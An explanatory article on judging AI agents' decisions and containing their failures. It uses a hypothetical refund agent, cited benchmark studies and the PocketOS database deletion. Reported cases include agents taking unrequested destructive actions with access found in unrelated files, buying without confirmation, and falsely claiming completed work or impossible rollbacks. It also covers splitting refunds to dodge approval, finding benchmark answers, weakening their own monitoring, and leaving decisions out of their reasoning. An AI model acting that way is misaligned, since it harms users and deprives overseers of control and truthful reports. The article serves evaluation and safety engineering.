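# Evaluating AI agents' decisions and containing their failures before they reach users

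## How an agent's mistake reaches a user

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it stops. It acts by calling tools, which are software functions that do things such as query a database, request a web page or make a payment. Companies use agents to write code, do research and deal with customers. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can question it before acting on it, but an agent may send a payment before anyone reviews its decision. The people who run agents therefore have to judge what an agent did, including the steps nobody watched. They also have to contain its mistakes, which means stopping an error before it affects a user, or limiting and reversing the effect.

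An imaginary online shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a week. Before the shop adds any checks, the agent gets 5% of the requests wrong. It has tools to look up orders, read the refund policy, issue refunds and send emails.

### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A refund agent can work the same way. Suppose a customer bought an $80 kettle and a $40 toaster in one order. The kettle arrived cracked, and she wants a refund for it.

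1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, joins her message to the shop's instructions and to a description of each tool. It sends the whole text, the prompt, to the model.
2. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the order. The model has no access to the database, so the harness runs the query and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
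3. The harness sends the longer prompt back. The model requests the refund policy, and the harness adds that too: a full refund for goods that arrive damaged.
4. The model requests a refund of $80. The harness calls the payment system, and the money leaves the shop.
5. The model requests an email to the customer, and the harness sends it.
6. The model produces a message with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the loop.

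The closing message in step 6 mainly signals that the turn is over. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on someone's machine, even though every turn ends with a short note about what the agent has done. The basic loop doesn't check the closing message against the state of the payment system. Each tool result also stays in the prompt and influences every later choice, so if the model misreads the order at step 2, the mistake still affects steps 4 and 5.

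### Fault, error and failure

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The trajectory is the ordered record of the run, including its inputs, stated reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls these the "trial" and the "transcript" and distinguishes them from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

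The guide adds that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Wang and colleagues also borrow three terms from older work on dependable computing. A fault is the cause of a deviation, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is a breach of what the user was promised. Suppose the model takes the kettle's price from the toaster's line of the order. The misreading is the fault, and the error is the wrong price, $40, now in the prompt. The failure occurs when the customer receives $40 instead of $80. The distinction is useful because an error can be caught before it causes a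 failure. If the payment tool compares the amount with the order and rejects it, the run contains a fault and an error, but the customer notices neither.

Without such a comparison, this is a silent failure, which means it gives no error signal and the run looks successful. The order lookup worked, the payment went through, and the customer got a polite email, so an engineer who searched the logs for crashes would find none.

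The kettle's real price, which could have prevented the mistake, was one line away in the trajectory. This seems to be common. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the fault typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory held evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The runs came from teams of agents, most of them working on research-style questions. A language model did the annotation and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the records. The exact percentages may not apply to a refund desk.

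### Where agents differ from ordinary software

A conventional refund program gives the same amount for the same order every time, but a language model's output varies between runs, so identical requests can lead to different tool calls. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. Variation matters even when every uninterrupted run ends well. In another example from the paper, an agent that fulfils orders charges the card before checking the stock on some runs and after on others. When it charges first, an interruption between the two steps leaves the customer paying for goods that the shop may not have.

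This changes what the shop's 5% means. If the same 500 kinds of request always went wrong, the shop could find them and give them to staff. It could not do this if failures were unpredictable, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish the two situations. A request that the agent handled correctly in Monday's test could also fail on Tuesday.

An agent's account of its own work can also be wrong while sounding normal. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers and are scored on the final state of a database. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), the agent ended by claiming it had completed the action. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail. Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases, a crude method, but human readers agreed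 with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. If the retail share held for the refund agent, about 235 of its 500 weekly mistakes would come with a message telling the customer that the action was complete.

The figure was much lower, 3%, on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Advani takes this as a hint that an outside check suppresses false claims, but notes that establishing the cause would take more settings of this kind. Broken tools add to the problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident, made-up result.

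An agent's mistakes can also have effects outside the model that remain after the agent is stopped or reset. Rabanser and colleagues report that the newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought some for $31.43, although it was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. Closing the program would not have returned the money. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to its state before the mistake would not change the account's name back.

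### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows how several small gaps in safeguards can combine to let an agent's mistake reach users. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored PocketOS's data. Crane and Railway have both published accounts of the incident. They agree on the sequence of events but disagree about how much blame Railway's design deserves.

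On Friday 24 April the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software that developers can change without affecting customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage unit that holds a database, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News. Nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent should have stopped and reported the mismatch, as its written instructions required. Crane writes in his X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules covered destructive commands. Those rules were text in a prompt, so they may have made a deletion less likely but could not block one.

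The agent needed authority to delete the volume, so it looked for an access token, a string of characters that authorizes whoever sends it to use a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it gave full access to his Railway account, including the power to delete storage. He blames Railway for offering no narrower kind. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the company's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The incident would have ended at this point if the token had worked only for domains, or if it had been kept where the agent could not read it.

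The agent then picked the wrong target. According to Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane for IBM in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the volume had the same name in staging and in production, the live system that customers use. Distinct names might have helped, and so might a harmless query beforehand to see which systems depended on the volume. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. Many headlines treated the reply as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of what it did. The guess may well have caused the deletion, but an explanation the model generated afterwards is weak evidence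 of that.

Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, and the whole incident took nine seconds. The same deletion through the company's website would have waited 48 hours, giving Crane time to cancel it. Abdelwahab explains that the agent had used an older route that lacked the delay. A delay there, or a confirmation that the agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to Crane, would have let Crane stop the deletion.

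The volume's backups also appeared to be gone. Crane found that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab said the deletion had spread to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable. If Crane had kept a recent copy with another provider, where the token couldn't reach it, he could have restored most of the data that evening. Instead, on Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, for Euronews, that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

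Railway recovered the data from disaster backups it held at a separate site. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored everything 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, according to Leib, or Monday, according to Farrant. He writes that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. If Cooper and Crane are both right, restoring the data took half an hour, but reaching the people who could do it took more than a day. A published emergency procedure might therefore have saved more time than any change to the agent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

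Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes to live systems. The agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would be impossible, but Vanlightly notes on his blog that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data.

### Where an error can be stopped

The earliest chance to stop a mistake is before the agent acts. Software or a person can check the proposed tool call and refuse it, and narrow permissions can rule out whole classes of calls in advance. In the cracked kettle example, a few lines of code in the payment tool would prevent the mistake by looking up the price of the returned item and rejecting any other amount.

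A check on the agent's answer before the customer receives it can compare the email with the payment record and hold back a message about a refund that does not exist. It would not have helped PocketOS, where the damage was complete before the agent had written any answer. When an agent's tools can destroy things, checking only its final answer is too late to prevent that damage.

A limited release reduces the number of people exposed to a mistake. If the shop tries a new version of its agent on 1% of requests, that version handles 100 requests in the first week, and at a 5% error rate five customers have a bad experience while the staff find out what is wrong. Reversal comes last, after the mistake has affected someone, as when the shop sends the missing $40 or Railway restores the volume.

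The basic sum for the refund agent is short. Of 10,000 requests a week, 5% go wrong, which makes 500. If checks catch 80% of those before they take effect, 100 still reach customers:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.80) = 100$$

Reversal reduces the harm from each of the 100, but it does not lower that figure, because a customer whose correct refund arrives a week late has still had the wrong one in the meantime.

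A second check that caught 80% of mistakes would reduce the remaining 100 to 20, provided it worked equally well on those the first check had missed. Anthropic compares layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the one before. This works only if the holes are in different places. If both checks rely on the wrong price in the prompt, both will pass the $40 refund, and the second check won't catch any more mistakes of that kind.

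The sum also gives every mistake the same weight. If each of the 100 customers is $40 short, the shop owes them $4,000 a week, which is annoying but easy to repair, whereas PocketOS lost its database to a single call. Rabanser and colleagues object to average success rates because an incomplete answer and a deleted file both count as one failure.

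## Record what the agent saw, chose and did

A customer writes on Thursday that she got $40 back for a kettle that cost $80. The agent handled her request on Monday and the model has no memory of it, so the engineer investigating depends on what the harness saved at the time.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step of a trajectory into the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action taken, and the result returned. These let an engineer follow the run, but she needs more detail to check it or rerun part of it.

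The most important thing to record is the exact input to every model call: the instructions, messages, earlier tool results, and available tools with their descriptions, in the order the model received them. Some harnesses shorten long prompts, so a fact from an early tool result can be missing from the prompt when the model makes its choice.

For each tool call, the harness should save the arguments and the raw result, before any code trims or reformats it. If the order system returned $80 and a formatting bug turned it into $40, the raw result lets an engineer see that the formatting code needs fixing rather than the model. The harness should also read the affected state directly, before and after any call that changes something. A payment tool can return "ok" after issuing the same refund twice, but the total refunded on the order would show the duplicate.

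The record should include version information because the model behind a name can change without notice. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how language models favor some tools over others, found unusually large variation in a DeepSeek model's choices. The study had used a generic address that always served the latest version, and one of the later runs took place after a silent update. The shop should log both the model it requested and the model the provider reports, as well as the versions of its own instructions, tools and harness.

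Recording times and costs helps expose a run that repeats the same lookup thirty times. The harness should also log its own interventions, such as retries, time limits and final answers that the harness wrote instead of the model.

### A trace of one refund

Here is the kettle run as a tree, with the mistake in it.

```
invoke_agent  refund-agent v14                10.5 s   $0.03
├─ chat  (model call 1)                        1.9 s
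│    input:   instructions, customer's message, 4 tools
│    choice:  look_up_order(order 5512)
├─ execute_tool  look_up_order                 0.2 s
│    result:  toaster $40; kettle $80
├─ chat  (model call 2)                        1.6 s
│    choice:  read_refund_policy()
├─ execute_tool  read_refund_policy            0.1 s
│    result:  damaged on arrival: full refund
├─ chat  (model call 3)                        2.4 s
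│    reason:  "The kettle arrived damaged, so a full refund is due."
│    choice:  issue_refund(order 5512, $40)
├─ execute_tool  issue_refund                  0.9 s
│    result:  ok
│    state:   refunded on order: $0 before, $40 after
├─ chat  (model call 4)                        2.1 s
│    choice:  send_email("We have refunded your kettle in full.")
├─ execute_tool  send_email                    0.3 s
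│    result:  sent
└─ chat  (model call 5)                        1.0 s
     choice:  closing message, no tool call
```

The run went wrong at model call 3. The prompt already contained the right price, and the agent's stated reason mentions a full refund, so the engineer can see within a minute that the agent requested the wrong amount. She can't yet tell why. The agent may have used the price of the toaster, which was $40, but $40 is also half the price of the kettle, so it may have decided on a partial refund without saying so.

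### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The operation names in the tree come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Spans nest inside one another, and the whole tree is a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual trace for an agent, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top, a `chat` span under it for each model call, and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

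OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out agreed names and meanings for fields that record the agent's version, the conversation, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the type of any error. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which would help to detect an unannounced model update.

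OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves most of the content out of a trace by default. A developer has to opt in to record the model's messages or the arguments and results of tool calls. The project also advises against recording tool descriptions by default, because they can be large. These defaults would make the kettle trace almost useless to the engineer, because it would look much like the trace of a correct refund. It would still list five model calls and four successful tool calls with their durations, but neither $40 nor $80 would appear.

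Some gaps remain even with everything switched on. The fields for a tool call don't include the state of the payment system before and after the call. The fields for a model call include token counts but not the price. The field for a tool's result covers only successful calls, so an engineer who wants the full text of an error may need to add her own field. Many tools run inside a company's own code, where automatic recording can miss them, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add spans for those tools by hand.

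The conventions still have the official status "Development". In June 2026 the project moved them into a separate repository so that their maintainers can make changes without waiting for the main release cycle, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, found no official release there as of 21 August. Wang also notes that the conventions can record an evaluator's score but don't produce one, and that they don't expose a model's private reasoning. Since field names may still change, a team should pin the version it uses and test its charts after every upgrade. A chart that queries an old field name may show zeros without any error.

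### Privacy, storage and sampling

A refund record can contain a customer's name, address and complaint, and perhaps a photograph of her kitchen. Developers can choose to record this content on the spans, an approach OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test systems. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference on the span. It has not yet documented a common way to write those references. The separate store would suit the shop, because the engineers who monitor response times don't need to read customers' messages.

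The harness should remove card numbers and passwords before it saves anything. But if it masks a name or a date that the model saw, the saved prompt is no longer exact, and a rerun may turn out differently. One compromise is to keep the exact prompt for a few weeks with tightly restricted access, and only a masked copy after that.

Large systems often keep only a sample of their traces. If the shop kept a random 1% of its 10,000 weekly runs, it would have 100 traces, about five of them with a mistake, and it would almost certainly have discarded the kettle run. The shop should keep every failed run and sample only the routine ones, which means choosing after each run has ended. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for sampling decisions at the start of a model call, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model, but none of them predicts whether a refund will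 be right.

The shop can't spot silent failures when a run ends, so it has to keep everything until customers have had time to complain or dispute payments. It can then delete some of the routine runs. At 100 kilobytes a run, a week of refunds would take up one gigabyte, which costs little to store. Longer tasks are harder to store, since a single trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens, as Huo and colleagues note. They advise keeping trajectories for at least the length of the rollout and indexing them by task, date and outcome.

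Thinning also distorts any later count. If the shop identified and kept all 500 failures and 1% of the 9,500 successes, it would hold 595 traces, 84% of them failures. To recover the true failure rate of 5%, it would have to count each success it kept 100 times.

The agent should have no control over these logs. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. A coding agent could also destroy evidence by mistake, for example by deleting the log folder to free disk space. The harness should write the log and immediately send each entry to a separate account, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either. The PocketOS agent found its access token in an unrelated file, and a log of raw tool results could easily contain one too.

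### What a stated reason can show

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they choose, and the harness can save it if the provider returns it. This text is useful for spotting possible errors, such as the conflict between "full refund" and the $40 in the kettle run. It is much weaker evidence of what caused a choice, because it can omit facts the model used or include facts that had no effect.

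Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, measured how often models act on information without mentioning it in their chain of thought. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a cue about the user's preferences, for instance that the user is conservative. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, with the same wording in both. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Fifteen models with downloadable weights answered each of the resulting 5,000 prompts three times.

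Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged from the answer alone whether the model had followed the cue, and from the reasoning alone whether the model had recorded a decision to tailor its answer. The researchers counted a case only if the model took no firm position on the same scenario without the cue.

Answers followed the cue in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue arrived through a tool, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unrecorded cases by at most 7 points.

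What matters most for oversight is the share of all cases in which the model follows the cue and never records the decision:

$$\text{unrecorded} = \text{followed} \times (1 - \text{recorded when followed})$$

If a model follows the cue in half of its runs and records the decision in 30% of those, it follows the cue without recording the decision in 35% of all runs (0.5 × 0.7). Searching the reasoning for an admission would miss all of these runs.

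This is a problem for a refund agent, which reads orders and policies through tools. The evidence is limited, though, because the scenarios tested preferences and opinions, and the researchers wrote the tool calls in advance. An answer can also agree with a cue by coincidence. Another grader model found more admissions for every model tested, but the main pattern held.

Where an engineer looks for an admission also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced a model's answer. The thinking text referred to the hint in about 88% of cases, but the visible answer did in only 33%, so a team that saved only the agent's messages would miss most of the references. The 88% comes from keyword matching, which is a looser test than a recorded decision. Such figures depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one classifier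 rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%.

An agent may also express a doubt and then ignore it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from a web search, a code executor and a second language model. On average, the agents adopted the corrupted search results 68% of the time. Agents sometimes adopted a corrupted result even when their reasoning questioned it or contained the correct answer.

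### Replaying one decision with one change

A stronger way to find out why an agent made a choice is to change one input and see whether the choice changes. The engineer restores the saved prompt from model call 3 and sends it to the same version of the model with the same settings. She reads the tool call that comes back but doesn't carry it out, so no money moves. She does this 100 times because the output varies. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to make the output repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes the same seed as making the same result only "more likely". Then she changes one thing in the prompt and runs it another 100 times.

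Suppose she gets these counts:

| Change to the saved prompt | Wrong refunds out of 100 | Wrong amount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $40 |
| Order of the four tools reversed | 26 | $40 |
| Refund tool's description adds "use the price of the returned item" | 8 | $40 |
| Toaster's price changed from $40 to $45 | 31 | $45 |

The change to the toaster's price showed that the agent is taking the refund amount from the toaster's line, which the trace had left unclear. The wrong refunds rose from $40 to $45. They would have stayed at $40 if the agent had been refunding half the price of the kettle.

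The new description cut the mistakes by 22 percentage points. Two samples of 100 will differ somewhat by chance, so the engineer works out a 95% margin for the difference:

$$22 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{30 \times 70}{100} + \frac{8 \times 92}{100}} \approx 22 \pm 10$$

The whole range is above zero, so the description very probably helps. Reversing the order of the tools made a difference of 4 points with a margin of 12, so there is no evidence here that the order matters. If she tried 20 changes that had no effect, about one would still look like a success by this test, so she should repeat any surprising result with fresh samples.

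Replay depends on a complete and accurate record, and it becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model. Huo and colleagues add that current testing frameworks offer little support for replay, so a team may have to build its own tools.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* to study what influences an agent's choice of tools and arguments. They built 450 tasks in which a model chooses its next action, and compared versions with trusted and untrusted evidence. The two versions led to different actions in 5.4% of cases when the evidence competed with the rest of the context, and in 1.7% when it supported the rest. The models, from several open-weight families, responded to text about a source's authority, but untrusted evidence still influenced their actions.

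The shop could run the same kind of test on its own agent. The agent should follow a sentence such as "damaged goods earn a double refund" when it appears in the refund policy, but not when it appears in a customer's email. The engineer can move the sentence from one to the other and count how many refunds change. If few do, the agent may be ignoring the sentence in both places or obeying it in both, so she also needs to test a version without the sentence to tell which.

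## Grade the decisions as well as the result

The engineer explained the kettle mistake by replaying one decision, but opened that run only because a customer had complained. To find the rest of the week's 500 mistakes, the shop has to decide what a correct run is and grade runs that nobody has complained about.

### Several right answers

A tester of ordinary software can usually write down the expected output and compare the actual output with it. Huo and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for agents because correctness is "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request has a range of acceptable runs. The refund agent can read either the policy or the order first, and it can word the email in many ways. If the shop lets customers choose store credit, even the final balances can differ between two correct runs.

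One way around this is to test properties that every acceptable run shares. For example, the refund should never exceed what the customer paid, whatever steps the agent takes. A tester can also compare two runs without knowing the right answer to either. If the kettle's price rises by $10, a full refund should rise by $10 too, and if the customer writes "broken" instead of "cracked", the refund shouldn't change. Software testers have used both methods for years, and Huo and colleagues see them as a starting point for testing agents.

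They also want teams to write automated tests that check the trajectory for these properties. Engineers often inspect trajectories in monitoring tools but rarely turn those checks into reusable tests. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered requirements such as security, privacy, resilience and policy compliance.

### Four kinds of check

A final-state check reads the database or payment system after the run and compares it with an answer key. tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, grades agents mainly this way. The check doesn't depend on which steps the agent took, but it needs an answer key, which the shop can write for test cases and doesn't have for live requests. When the right response is to change nothing, the check also can't distinguish an agent that handled the request correctly from one that did nothing. *Veritas* (2026),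 a study of automatic checkers, found 24 airline tasks in tau2-bench whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged.

A trajectory rule is a few lines of code that check the record of a run, for example to confirm that the agent looked up the order before refunding it. Rules take little compute, give the same result every time and work on live requests, but they can only use the fields in the record. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount but no item, so a rule can cap the kettle customer's refund at her order total of $120, but the mistaken $40 refund would still pass. Adding an item field to the tool would let the rule require the item's exact price.

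Scoring single decisions means checking, for each tool call, whether the agent chose a suitable tool at that point, passed the right arguments, and used the result correctly. In the kettle run, the agent chose the right tool but passed the wrong amount, and it misused the result of the order lookup.

A grader model reads the trajectory after the run and judges it against written criteria. It can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether the email answers the customer's question. This requires at least one more model call per run, and the grader sometimes makes mistakes.

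### The refund agent's checks

| Kind of check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Final state | The total refunded on the order equals the amount in the answer key |
| Final state | No other order or account has changed |
| Final state | The customer has exactly one email about the outcome |
| Rule | The sender's address matches the order's account before the agent reveals details or refunds anything |
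| Rule | The agent has looked up the order and read the policy before requesting a refund |
| Rule | All refunds on the order add up to no more than the customer paid |
| Rule | Staff have given approval before the order's refunds pass $200 |
| Decision | A competent employee could have chosen this tool, given what the prompt contained at that point |
| Decision | The order number and amount fit the customer's message and the order record |
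| Decision | The next step fits the result, so no message of success follows an error |
| Grader model | The agent understood which item the customer meant and what she wanted done |
| Grader model | Every statement about the policy matches the policy's text |
| Grader model | Every claim about money or actions matches a tool call and its result |
| Grader model | The email answers each question the customer asked |

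The shop should record a separate verdict for each line, because in a single average a polite email could offset a missing approval. Huo and colleagues advise basing the launch decision on acceptance criteria measured over many runs, such as a minimum share of correct refunds and a maximum share of policy violations.

Two more runs show why the shop needs several kinds of check. In the first, a customer returns a $320 coffee machine. The policy requires staff approval for refunds above $200, and the agent avoids this by issuing two refunds of $160. The customer gets the right amount and an accurate email, so the run would pass a check of the final state. It would also pass a rule that checked each call separately. The rule in the table adds the refunds together, so it catches the missing approval.

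In the second run, a customer paid $80 for a kettle, but a faulty data import changed the price on her order record to $60. She doesn't mention the price in her message. The agent looks up the order, reads the policy, refunds $60 and tells her so. Each decision is sound given what the agent could see, but the refund is $20 short. An engineer who saw only the failed result might spend a day rewriting the agent's instructions, when the fault is in the database.

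| Kind of check | Original kettle run ($40) | Coffee machine, split refund | Wrong price on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Rules | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Decisions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Grader model | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The grader model fails the original kettle run because the email claimed a full refund and the payment was for half the price.

### Should the route count?

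The main evidence for grading an agent's decisions comes from *Beyond Task Completion*, by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who ran three models from 2025 on tau-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then graded each run. Four of its criteria checked whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether its statements about the policy matched the policy's text, whether the actions it claimed matched its tool calls, and whether the facts it reported matched the tools' results. Two more covered the user's wishes and questions. A successful run that failed any of these six criteria counted as a "corrupt success".

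Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% once corrupt successes no longer counted. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3. Some agents misstated the rules or invented flight details. After users confirmed an action, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry it out but never made the tool call.

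These percentages don't measure how many runs were harmful, because the scoring treats a misstated rule as seriously as a forbidden payment. But the study does show that a run can end with a correct database despite the agent's errors, or through luck. The simulated user sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out, and some of those runs passed by accident. Agents can also take shortcuts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent that was supposed to reproduce a research result by running code but instead found the answer in the benchmark's public dataset.

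The objection to grading the route is that a prescribed sequence may only reflect the habits of whoever wrote it. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited tau-bench and found a task that required updates to the flight, the passenger and the baggage. The answer key accepted only one order, although the policy allowed several. Answer keys for the result can be just as narrow. In another task, the agent could book a flight with no bags or with three free ones, but the key accepted only the booking without bags. Grading the result is fair to alternatives only if the key includes every acceptable end state.

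The shop can avoid most of this conflict by grading only whether the agent did something it must not do, and otherwise letting it choose its own steps. The shop has a reason to require approval before a large refund, but no reason to care whether the agent reads the policy or the order first. Cuadron and colleagues offer some support for this approach by comparing the number of actions in each run with the number in a reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed something cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. For GPT-5, lookups had no clear effect. The contrast is partly a result of how tau-bench defines success, which depends mostly on the database, and lookups don't change the database. An extra lookup can still do harm, for example if the agent reads another customer's order.

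### How far to trust a grader model

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading. Suppose two graders each fail a random 5% of the refund runs. They will still agree on 90.5% of runs, almost always because both passed them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two graders agreed on 92% of runs, kappa would be only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so values from different samples aren't strictly comparable.

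How often graders agree depends heavily on what they judge. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* used two Claude models to label 216 runs from RetryRealistic, its test environment. The models agreed on 67% when sorting runs into behavior categories, such as retry loops and drift from the goal (kappa 0.58), and on 94% when checking final answers against known correct answers (kappa 0.91). Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that either was right.

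In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often a grader model agreed with a person on whether an agent had noticed a problem with a tool's result. Kraishan labeled 100 trials without seeing the grader's verdicts. With three labels (no reaction, acknowledged the problem, noticed it but explained it away), agreement measured by kappa was 0.47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, Kraishan chose "acknowledged" and the grader chose "explained away". Kraishan therefore merged the labels into yes or no, which raised kappa to 0.69, and based no conclusions on the finer distinction.

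Cao and colleagues report higher figures for GPT-5 as a grader. They confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled verdicts (89%) and about 94–95% of the 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes. In one false alarm, GPT-5 treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different in meaning. The review of the 131 flagged runs measures how often GPT-5's flags were right, but not how many violations it missed.

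### Errors in the answer key

A grader that matches the answer key perfectly can still be wrong, because the key may contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on the audit by Cuadron and colleagues, count 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks as flawed. In one, the key required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only if the customer changed or canceled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task. In other tasks, the user asked to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file, and only one counted as correct.

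Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The revision also clarified vague instructions, so some of the gain may come from easier tasks rather than fairer grading.

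Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 flawed tasks instead of repairing them. In the Princeton team's online results, GPT-5.2 (xhigh) has an accuracy of 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the remaining 26. Its calibration score, which measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, rises from 0.68 to 0.81. The researchers expected this, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when an incorrect answer key marks it wrong. Measured safety also improved for most agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The 26 remaining tasks may also be easier than the 24 dropped ones.

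Dropping tasks can raise a reliability score without any change in the agent. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, five times on each airline task. When the researchers excluded tasks with faulty answer keys, the share of tasks GPT-4o passed all five times rose from 20% (10 of 50) to 29% (10 of 34).

The 26 remaining tasks may also have flaws. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked detail, so at least seven of the 26 must be among them. They also found that tau2-bench had inherited the flaws in the airline and retail tasks when it was released, so some of the closing messages that Advani counted as false in tau2-bench may have been true.

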